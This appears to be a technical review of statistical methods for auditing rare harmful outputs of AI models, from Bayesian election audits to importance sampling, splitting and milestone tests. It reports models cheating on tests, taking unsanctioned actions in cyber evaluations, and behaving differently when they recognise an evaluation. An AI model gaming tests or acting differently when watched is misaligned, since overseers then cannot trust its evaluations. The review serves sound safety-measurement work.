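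*A Bayesian Method for Auditing Elections*, by Rivest and Shen, proposes a Bayesian alternative: an audit that stops when the probability that this particular outcome is wrong, the "upset probability", is low enough. *Bayesian Election Audits in One Page* (Malagon and Rivest, 2018) explains how a computer can estimate it. The program starts with the sampled ballots and one extra vote for each candidate. These extra votes act as the prior. The program then copies randomly chosen votes from this growing pile until it has a full set of ballots, and removes the extra votes. It repeats this hundreds of times, and the share of sets in which someone other than the reported winner wins is the estimated upset probability. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (Rivest, 2018) adds that the method works with any voting system, including ranked-choice voting.

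Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020), in *Bayesian Audits Are Average But Risk-Limiting Audits are Above Average*, object that this probability, called the upset probability, doesn't exist until someone invents a prior for the votes. They also show that it can be far lower than the risk. They simulated Bayesian audits of a 2017 Virginia race with a one-vote margin, after swapping the winner and loser. With a 5% limit on the upset probability, the audits failed to correct the wrong outcome 43% of the time. The failure rate was so far above the limit because the prior spread its weight over all margins, including large ones where errors are easier to detect than in a one-vote race.

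In *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections*, however, Vora (2019) shows that a traditional risk-limiting audit is a Bayesian audit with a particular prior. This prior assumes that if the reported winner did not win, the vote was a tie, which is the hardest error to detect. More generally, a Bayesian audit is risk-limiting if its prior puts all the probability it gives to wrong outcomes on the narrowest possible loss.

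*A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) extends this to any prior, provided the limit on the upset probability is strict enough. In an election with 20,000 ballots and a sample of at most 2,000, a uniform prior needs an upset limit of 0.2% to keep the risk at 5%. At equal risk, neither the Bayesian audit nor the risk-limiting audit always needs fewer ballots. When the winner has 52% of the vote, the Bayesian audit with a uniform prior needs 1,623 ballots on average, and a risk-limiting audit designed for a 55% share needs 1,549. When the winner has 70%, the averages are 46 and 85.

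A regulator of AI models would need a similar adjustment. Suppose it approves a model after a clean audit large enough to bring the posterior probability that the model's rate is 0.1% or more down to 5%. By our calculation, the uniform prior requires about 3,000 outputs, and a model with a rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. Jeffreys's prior requires only about 1,920, which gives that model a 15% chance. To reduce that chance to 5%, the regulator would have to lower its limit on the posterior probability from 5% to 1.4%.

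Limiting the risk doesn't give the reader of a single report the probability that its conclusion is wrong. This is less of a problem for elections, because a full hand count eventually confirms every correct outcome. Even if half of all reported outcomes were wrong, a 5% risk limit would keep the share of wrong outcomes among the confirmed ones below 5%. An audit of a model has no equivalent of the full count, so many safe models fail, and the share of passes that are wrong can be larger, as in the example of 2,000 models, where it was 11%.

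### How much the prior matters

The main objection to priors is that they determine the answer when the data are weakest. Kerman notes that after a count of zero, the posterior's percentiles, in units of 1/n, depend only on the prior. Three priors that their supporters consider neutral give bounds from 0.049% to 0.100%. The clean audit can't show which prior is best, so a developer could choose the one that gives the most flattering bound.

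Winkler and colleagues accept that the answer is sensitive to the prior, but see this as a reason to choose the prior carefully. Using a standard method doesn't avoid that choice, since the exact bound matches the one given by one neutral prior and not the others. A proper prior also protects against the winning strategies in Buehler's game, though a badly chosen one protects equally well.

Readers could instead apply their own priors. Glazer and colleagues recall that Rivest and Shen considered letting each observer of an election bring a prior, and continuing the audit until every observer was satisfied. One observer with an extreme prior could then force a full hand count. In an audit of a model, such an observer could prevent approval indefinitely. Publishing the count and sample size, with results for several priors chosen in advance, avoids this problem but leaves the decision to the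 reader.

Auditing more outputs helps if the threshold stays fixed. If each audit of the 2,000 models covers 10,000 outputs instead of 3,000, we calculate that the share of clean audits that come from models above 0.1% falls from 11% to 0.09%. If nine in ten models had the higher rate, the share would fall from 52% to 0.8%. People with quite different priors could then agree that a model with a clean audit was probably below the threshold. But clean audits would be rare, because even a model with a rate of 0.05%, half the threshold, has only a 0.7% chance of producing 10,000 harmless outputs in a row.

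## What do AI safety evaluations show when no harmful output is seen?

Most public safety test sets for language models are too small to bring the 95% upper bound on a model's harmful rate down to 1 in 1,000, even if every answer is harmless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. If a model answers all 2,100 harmlessly, the exact bound is 0.14%. The same result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives a bound of 0.57%.

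A model that produces harmful output on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of showing no harmful output on AdvBench, and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. Bringing it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, assuming the prompts act as independent trials.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing two possible rates, a higher one p and a lower one rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

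likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a 44% chance instead of 50%. For the clean audit of 3,000 outputs, we calculate a ratio of 0.22, which lowers that chance from 50% to 18%.

The likelihood ratio describes the observed result because it uses only the probability of that result. Coverage also depends on results that did not occur, and therefore on when the auditor would have stopped. At a true rate of 0.1%, an auditor who stops at 3,000 outputs has a 5.0% chance of making a false claim. The chance rises to 9.4% if the auditor would have continued to as many as 6,300 outputs to get a low enough bound. If both auditors find no harmful outputs in the first 3,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.22 for both.

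A reader of one clean report wants to know the chance that the model has the higher rate, and the ratio can also be used to calculate it. In the earlier example of 2,000 models, a ratio of 0.12 turns even odds into an 11% chance. But the reader has to supply the starting odds and choose which rates to compare. For the same 3,000 outputs at p = 0.1%, changing the lower rate from 0.05% to 0.01% reduces the ratio from 0.22 to 0.07.

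### The rate below which a clean test says little

Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

Kaur sets r to one half because 50% is the reduction in harm most often claimed in safety reports. The table gives the number of prompts needed at three values of the higher rate.

| Aim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
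| A clean result halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with the higher rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean result cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| A clean result cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur derives the required ratio from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs the ratio in the last row.

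For a fixed number of prompts, the same formula gives the lowest rate against which a clean result provides a chosen strength of evidence. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only for rates above about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers concerned about rarer harms should stop asking for larger test sets and use other kinds of evidence. The choice of r matters little, since by our calculation comparing the higher rate with a rate of zero only halves this limit. The required strength of evidence matters more. Cutting the odds a hundredfold with 100,000 prompts is possible only for rates above about 0.009%.

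Kaur also argues against dismissing safety tests altogether. At a rate of 1%, a clean AdvBench result cuts the odds about fourteenfold and is stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. The two results are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.023% for 3,000. With 3,000 prompts, one harmful output favours a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of 2.2, because a model with the higher rate would produce three on average.

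The formula also covers red-teaming campaigns, in which an expert adapts each attack to the model's earlier responses. Each campaign counts as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, and the two rates become the chances that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. With illustrative chances of 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 harmless answers do when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. With chances of 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns cut the odds less than eightfold. To measure the chance of success against an unsafe model, a developer has to run the campaign against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check.

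### What developers have reported

Published results often lack the numbers needed to calculate a bound. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) searched documents from January 2025 to August 2026 for one zero or near-zero result from each of eight developers. Three of the selected results had a count and a denominator. These three come from tests of ability, so the event is a solved task rather than a harmful output. We calculated the bounds ourselves.

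| Model | Result | What counts as one trial | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One attempt at a single task | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | One task, with 30 attempts | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | One hacking challenge, with 5 to 30 attempts | 21% |

The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects, which might be an exact zero or a small rate rounded down. Singh found no suitable document from Mistral. The search favoured the earliest qualifying document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

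The 53% bound is based on the four tasks rather than the 120 attempts (30 per task) because attempts at the same task are not independent trials of the model's general ability. A model that lacks a technique the task requires will probably fail all 30 times, and those failures are little evidence of how it would do on a fifth task. If all 120 failures were independent, the bound would be 2.5%. Even the 53% bound holds only if the four tasks were a random sample from a larger collection. The 26% bound for o3-mini applies only to the one task it attempted.

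*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, avoids this mistake by defining a trial in advance. If an agent searches several times and keeps the best result, the whole search is one trial. If 96 trials produce no event, the upper bound on the event rate is 4.7% at 99% confidence. The protocol also states the chance that 96 trials would miss a rare event, which is 38% if the true rate is 1%.

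More recent figures have similar gaps. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a comparison by the AI security company Gray Swan of how often models get around the rules to earn a higher score without doing the task. The lowest rate was 0.8% "in 25 test scenarios", for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Since 0.8% of 25 is less than one scenario, the figure must average over repeated runs or partial scores, but the article doesn't give the number of runs. One failure in 125 independent runs would give a 95% upper bound of 3.7%, and ten in 1,250 would give 1.4%. If all the failures came from one of the 25 scenarios, up to 17.6% of similar scenarios might cause them. The published 0.8% therefore doesn't support any particular confidence statement.

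The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published counts of cheating by AI models, though the cheating was not rare. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs of cybersecurity tests, or 14.1%, and the rates for four other models ranged from 7.8% to 12.6%. If the 475 runs were independent, the two-sided 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 18%. But AISI warns that its monitor may have missed some attempts, so the lower bound is better supported than the upper bound.

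Pooling results across models can also mislead. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. The runs covered seven models, but only two took unsanctioned actions, so the overall rate of 8% describes no single model well. If each model had about 17 runs, the upper bound on the rate for each of the other five would be 16%.

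### Ten outputs from the same prompt

Auditors of harmful outputs face the same problem when they sample a prompt repeatedly. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per response, which is the rate relevant to users.

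In our own calculation, the clean audit's 3,000 outputs come from 300 prompts, with ten outputs each. If outputs from the same prompt are no more alike than outputs from different prompts, the 95% upper bound is 0.0998%, as before. If all ten outputs from a prompt always agree, the auditor effectively has 300 cases and the bound is 0.99%. Between these extremes, the bound depends on the within-prompt correlation ρ, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

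The standard correction divides the number of outputs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 outputs count as about 545 independent ones and the bound is about 0.55%. Kaur considers this only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own harmful rate, drawn from a Beta distribution.

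| Within-prompt correlation | Bound using the design effect | Bound using the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 0.77% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The two columns differ because the correlation alone doesn't determine how often an audit finds no harmful outputs. For example, if a few prompts produce harmful outputs half the time and the rest never do, the correlation is about 0.5 and the bound is 0.50%. We find that this is the least favourable pattern for that correlation, so the design effect is slightly conservative.

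A clean audit contains no information about the correlation, because an auditor estimates it by checking whether harmful outputs tend to come from the same prompts, and there are no harmful outputs to check. A harmful rate of zero fits the data perfectly whatever the correlation is. Kaur's template for reporting results requires a correlation "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", and after a clean run the auditor can only give an upper bound. Without other evidence, the only safe upper bound is 1, which means counting prompts instead of outputs and reporting 0.99%.

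Earlier audits that found harmful outputs could justify a lower figure. So could a milder, more common event in the same audit, such as a borderline answer, if it clusters as harmful outputs do. It is simpler to draw one output from each of 3,000 prompts, but prompts written from the same template may still produce similar results. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample to 29% of its size, which would raise the bound for 3,000 prompts to 0.34%.

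### Which conditional statements are available

An auditor can avoid the correlation problem by limiting the claim to the 300 prompts tested. With those prompts fixed, the ten outputs from each are independent draws if the model generates them separately. Let pᵢ be the harmful rate for prompt i. The chance of a clean audit is the product of (1 − pᵢ)^10 over all the prompts, which is at most (1 − the average rate)^3000. The bound of 0.0998% is therefore valid for the average rate over those 300 prompts, whatever the correlation, but it doesn't apply to any other prompt.

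The auditor can also state a bound for each category of prompt. Suppose an audit has 3,000 separate prompts, 300 in each of ten categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. If none produces harmful output, the 95% upper bound for any one category is 0.99%. To have 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, the auditor has to raise each to 1.75%. The overall bound of 0.0998% is valid only if the ten categories are equally common in the traffic the claim covers. A developer who reports only the overall bound tells readers little about the category that worries them most.

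As in the coin-toss audit, the auditor can also condition on the number of cases obtained and on which judge checked them. If a server fault unrelated to harm destroys 150 of the 3,000 outputs, the bound from the remaining 2,850 is 0.105%. If two judges each check half of the 3,000 outputs, the bound for each half is 0.20%, which is then adjusted for the harmful outputs that judge tends to miss.

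### When the model behaves differently in a test

Even a perfectly independent sample bounds the rate of harmful output only under the conditions in which the auditor drew it. The chance of seeing no harmful output in n samples is (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate under test conditions, not in deployment. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the upper bound on the test rate from 0.0998% to 0.230%, but the deployment rate could be 5% without contradicting either figure.

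The rate of harm in use can differ from the rate in testing because users send different requests. Kaur compared the test sets AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison can't show how closely the test sets resemble real attacks. An auditor who knows what share of traffic the test omitted can still bound the overall rate. Suppose 1% of requests are unlike anything in the test, and the bound for the rest is 0.1%. Even if every omitted request led to harm, the overall rate would be at most about 1.1%.

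The model may also recognise the test, which is a harder problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report for AISI, that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test. It did not necessarily conclude that it was, or change its behaviour, each time. If 96% of the outputs in the clean audit of 3,000 contained such reasoning, only 120 would be free of it, and those alone would give an upper bound of 2.5%. Even that bound would assume that a model never recognises a test without writing that it has.

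OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models' awareness of being tested can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real programming sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

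The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed the purpose, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The matching of test cases to real ones was approximate, but the gaps between them are more than a hundred times as large as a bound of 0.1%. The models also looked less safe in the test than in real use, so an auditor can't assume that a test makes every model look safer than it is. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so such a test can help to rank models even when it gives the wrong rate.

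To correct a bound for test awareness, an auditor would need to know how much that awareness changes the rate of harmful output. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no estimate of this effect. The card reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice, but it doesn't report whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

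More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data, though it lists test awareness and the range of scenarios among its limitations. OpenAI notes that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, so developers have to repeat this check for each new model. If such evidence showed that a model's rate of harmful output in deployment was at most ten times its rate in tests, the clean audit of 3,000 outputs would support an upper bound of about 1% in deployment. The 95% confidence would cover only the sampling error, so the factor of ten would need its own justification.

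## How are rates too small to count estimated, and how far can their error bars be trusted?

To estimate a rate by counting, an auditor has to see the event many times. After x events, the usual 95% error bar extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate on either side, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 100 events. If a model produces harmful output once in a million times, the auditor would need about 100 million outputs to see that many.

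The plus-or-minus formula gives 0 ± 0 when the count is zero, and any other unusually low count also makes both the estimate and its error bar too small. Suppose an audit is large enough to expect five harmful outputs. A count of eight gives 8 ± 5.5, which includes five, but a count of two gives 2 ± 2.8, which doesn't. We calculate that the interval contains the true value in 87% of such audits, and that nearly all the failures occur at counts of two or fewer.

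An auditor can avoid this by sampling until the 30th harmful output. The error bar is then always 36% of the estimate, and we calculate that it covers the true rate about 95% of the time. But at a rate of one in a million, this takes about 30 million outputs. The methods below need far fewer because they replace the missing events with assumptions about the model, but their error bars usually don't include the uncertainty in those assumptions.

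### Importance sampling with a steered model

In importance sampling, the auditor draws outputs from a second model that produces harm more often, then corrects for the difference. If an output has probability p under the audited model and q under the second model, it counts as p/q of an event. A harmful output that the second model produces 1,000 times as often therefore counts as a thousandth of an event. After k draws,

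estimated rate = (1/k) × (sum of p/q over the harmful outputs)

Over repeated runs, this estimate averages exactly the true rate, provided the second model can produce every harmful output that the audited model can.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this to the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed query. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations produces a steered model that refuses less.
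2. Bring the steered model closer to the original, either by blending their probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens.
3. Try many settings on a tenth of the queries, and keep the one that gives the most probability to the harmful outputs found, weighted by p/q.
4. Draw 1,000 outputs per query with that setting and apply the formula.

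The tests used five open models and 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, but with 10,000 random outputs per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. The importance sampling estimates, from 1,000 draws, mostly agreed with the rates from these 10,000 outputs. The paper reports that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

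However, the comparison leaves out every query that produced no harmful output in 10,000 ordinary samples. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is included only if ordinary sampling finds at least one event, and its measured rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. The comparison therefore left the lowest estimates largely unchecked. One estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², and an auditor would need about 200 billion ordinary outputs to expect a single event at that rate. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, but one rewording raised it to 14%.

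The method also requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate.

### When the sampler misses a route to harm

The usual error bar for importance sampling comes from how much the weighted results vary between draws. The estimate comes from the same draws, so a kind of harm that the steered model rarely produces can be missing from both the estimate and its error bar.

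In our own example, the true harmful rate is 10 per 100,000. A tenth of the harmful outputs take a familiar form, which the steered model produces in half of its draws. The other nine-tenths take another form, such as harmful instructions hidden in a story, which the steered model produces only once in 20,000 draws. Each harmful output of the familiar form counts as 0.00002 of an event, and each one of the other form counts as 1.8 events. The table shows results for runs of 10,000 draws, with negative lower limits replaced by zero.

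| Draws from the rare route | Share of runs | Estimate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.0 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 1 | 30% | 19 | 0 to 54 |
| 2 | 8% | 37 | 0 to 87 |

The estimates average 10 per 100,000, as the theory predicts, but no run gives an estimate between 1.1 and 18. In 61% of runs the estimate is a tenth of the true rate, with an error bar of 2%. The intervals contain the true rate in only 39% of runs.

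An ordinary audit of 10,000 outputs would do better on this measure, because its exact upper bound is never below 30 per 100,000 and so always exceeds the true rate here. Taking 60,000 draws from the steered model would reduce the chance of missing the rare route to 5%, but an auditor who doesn't know the route exists has no reason to take that many.

Tuning can make the problem worse because the auditor chooses the steered model's settings using the harmful outputs found so far. A route to harmful output that was missed under every trial setting has no influence on that choice.

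### What could the auditor condition on?

In the example, all the intervals from the 61% of runs that miss the route are wrong, and practically all the others are right. Conditional confidence would help if the auditor could tell the two groups apart. A natural candidate is the effective number of draws, which measures how evenly the harmful outputs contribute to the estimate:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

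where each harmful output's weight is its p/q. A run that misses the rare route has about 5,000 harmful outputs with equal weights, so its effective number is 5,000. A run that finds the route once has an effective number of 1.1, because one output supplies almost the whole estimate. The run that looks better by this measure has the wrong interval.

A high effective number therefore doesn't show that an interval is reliable, though a low one is a useful warning. If the rare route held no harm, a run with an effective number of 5,000 would usually give a correct interval. But coverage among runs with that effective number depends on how much harm the sampler missed, just as coverage among clean audits depends on the true rate. Neither the effective number nor the spread of the weights is ancillary.

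The auditor can also check whether the weights of all the draws, including the harmless ones, average about 1. This check catches large failures, but the missed route accounts for only 0.009% of the audited model's outputs, so missing it lowers the expected average only from 1 to 0.99991. If the weights vary by just 1%, chance alone moves the average of 10,000 draws by about that much.

Blending the two models' next-token probabilities gives every output some chance of appearing, but the chance can be tiny. With an equal blend, each token can halve an output's probability relative to the audited model, so a 20-token output can be about a million times rarer in the sample than in ordinary use.

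A safer design draws some whole outputs from the unmodified model. The number of these draws is part of the design, so the auditor can condition on it. If 5,000 of the 10,000 draws come from the unmodified model and none is harmful, the exact upper bound from those draws is 0.06%, whatever routes the steered model misses. Any claim of a much lower rate depends on the steered model reaching all the important routes. Auditors can test this by building samplers in different ways, for example with prompts or extra training instead of steering. If the samplers disagree, at least one has missed something, but they may agree only because they all miss the same route.

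### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event without the need to wait for one, by multiplying the probabilities of more common steps towards it. If each of 23 steps has a 40% chance, given the one before, the chance of completing all of them is about 7 in 10 billion.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. Each input's score is the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, so the score is negative until the target becomes the top choice. The algorithm starts with 2,000 sets of activations from random inputs and discards the 60% with the lowest scores. It replaces them with copies of the remaining sets, then changes all the sets in small random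 steps that keep their scores above the current threshold. It repeats this process until the target token is the top choice, then multiplies together the fractions kept in each round to get the estimate.

The random steps need a rule for which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu use a fitted distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and the method estimates the event's probability under it. This estimate is accurate for the real model only if the distribution fits well far out in the tails.

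The method was tested on small models with one, two or four layers, for tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It was run five times on each of 264 targets to see how much the estimates vary by chance, and the typical spread between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.3. The errors varied much more from one target to another, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 3.1 on the same scale, or factors of 5 to more than 1,000. An auditor who based the error bar on repeated runs would therefore report a small uncertainty for estimates that could be a thousand times too low.

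The fitted distribution seems to explain many of these errors. On the hardest type of input, the method's estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for 1 of 12 targets, compared with 11 of 12 when a normal distribution was used instead. The usual checks on the random steps showed no problem, even in runs with severe underestimates. Repeated runs share the same fitted distribution, so their estimates can be close to each other and still be wrong.

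### How to score estimates of tiny probabilities

Comparing such methods requires a score, and the common ones have trouble with rare events. Ordinary squared error hardly distinguishes an estimate of zero from a true rate of one in a million. Scores based on ratios or logarithms become infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that avoids both problems. If q is the true rate and p the estimate, the penalty is

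∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at p = 0. Multiplying by q^(α − 2) makes the penalty for an error of a given factor about the same at every rate. The setting α controls whether overestimates or underestimates are penalized more. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor are penalized about equally. At α = 2, we calculate that a tenfold underestimate is penalized 4.8 times as much as a tenfold overestimate, and a thousandfold underestimate 168 times as much as a thousandfold overestimate.

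This choice can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the table, lower scores are better. The other method there, QLD, recombines parts of the activations from different inputs as if they were independent, and tends to overestimate.

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
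| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

For a safety audit, where underestimates are usually the worse mistake, the last two columns matter more, and QLD wins.

These scores also require the true rates, so they can rank methods on a benchmark but can't show whether a new estimate is right. The benchmark's rates are also uncertain, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a rate of one in a billion occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the standard error of its reference rate is 48% of the rate. The tests also don't show how splitting performs on large models or on harmful answers, which involve many tokens rather than one.

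### Lower bounds that are certain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a given output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this to find a lower bound, with no sampling error, on the rate of harmful answers to a prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token, and search it for harmful ones. The total probability of the harmful answers they find can't exceed the true harmful rate.

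The search favours branches that are probable and whose activations resemble those of known harmful answers. If these criteria guide the search poorly, it finds less harm and gives a smaller lower bound, but the bound is still correct. In importance sampling, poor guidance can make the stated interval wrong.

One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a bomb and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 5.2%. With the same budget, the tree search gave a proven lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ on the rate. A billion runs of that prompt under the same settings would therefore produce at least 425 harmful answers on average.

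This lower bound is true in every run, so it needs no confidence level and the post-data problem doesn't arise. But it applies only to one prompt, one definition of harm and one set of sampling settings. The definition must also treat an answer as harmful once any part of it is harmful, whatever follows. A word list meets this requirement automatically, but it also classes an answer as harmful when it names a chemical only to warn against it.

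A small lower bound is not evidence of safety, because the search may have missed most of the harm. The upper end of the range still comes from sampling, and here it is more than 100,000 times the lower end. To prove an upper bound of 0.1% in the same way, the auditor would have to find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to 99.9%. If the model's top choice has a 90% chance at each of 128 tokens, the most likely full-length answer has a probability of about 1.4 in a million. By our calculation, the proof would need more than 700,000 such answers, even if all of them were that likely.

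### Testing a long task one milestone at a time

The harmful event may be an AI agent completing a long task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators can divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one from a prepared state. If every attempt at every milestone fails, they want a bound on the chance that the agent completes the whole task.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out such bounds for an agent that makes many attempts. In one example, the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the evaluator rules out every set of success probabilities that would produce all 40 failures less than 2.5% of the time. Among the remaining sets, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when each probability is 8.8%, which gives an upper bound of 0.006%, or about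 1 in 16,600.

The number of attempts this allows, where an attempt is one try at one milestone, depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of finishing within B attempts is at most (B − 3) times the product. That chance stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in any of its attempts, and the chance stays below 1% for at most 10 attempts. The claim that the same 40 failures support therefore depends on whether the agent keeps its progress in deployment, which the tests don't measure.

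Multiplying the milestone probabilities makes the evidence look very strong. We calculate that an evaluator would need about 61,000 failed runs to show directly that a full run succeeds at most once in 16,600 times. The 40 short tests can replace those runs only under the strict assumption that, whatever has happened earlier in deployment, the agent's chance of passing each milestone is no higher than in the test.

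A shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose a security flaw is present in 8.8% of deployments, and the agent passes every milestone when the flaw is present and none when it is absent. Tests in separate environments would show an 8.8% success rate at each milestone. But the agent would also complete the whole task in 8.8% of deployments, about 1,500 times the rate given by multiplying the milestone success rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't check for such causes, and cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), where milestone methods sometimes underestimated success on the full task.

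Even if the assumption holds, 97.5% confidence doesn't mean a 97.5% probability that this particular bound is correct. In the real record behind the example, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all their unaided attempts at a four-milestone task. The original evaluators used uniform priors and reported a 97.5% Bayesian upper bound of just under 1 in 2,700 for one full run. With the same priors, we calculate only about an 83% posterior probability that the rate is below 1 in 16,600. A uniform prior gives almost the same bound as the exact method for a single rate, but not for the product of four uncertain probabilities.

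If evaluators fix the number of tests at each milestone in advance, a clean record supports claims about every number of attempts and every risk level at once, with 97.5% confidence that all of them are right. Evaluators can therefore wait until after the tests to choose which of these claims to report. But if they choose which milestones to count after seeing the results, they have to recalculate the confidence for the whole procedure.

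### From tested queries to deployment

Even if the estimates for the tested queries are accurate, auditors still don't know what users will ask, and small differences in wording can greatly change the rate of harmful responses. For one request to Phi-4, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates a rate of about one in a million, but 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

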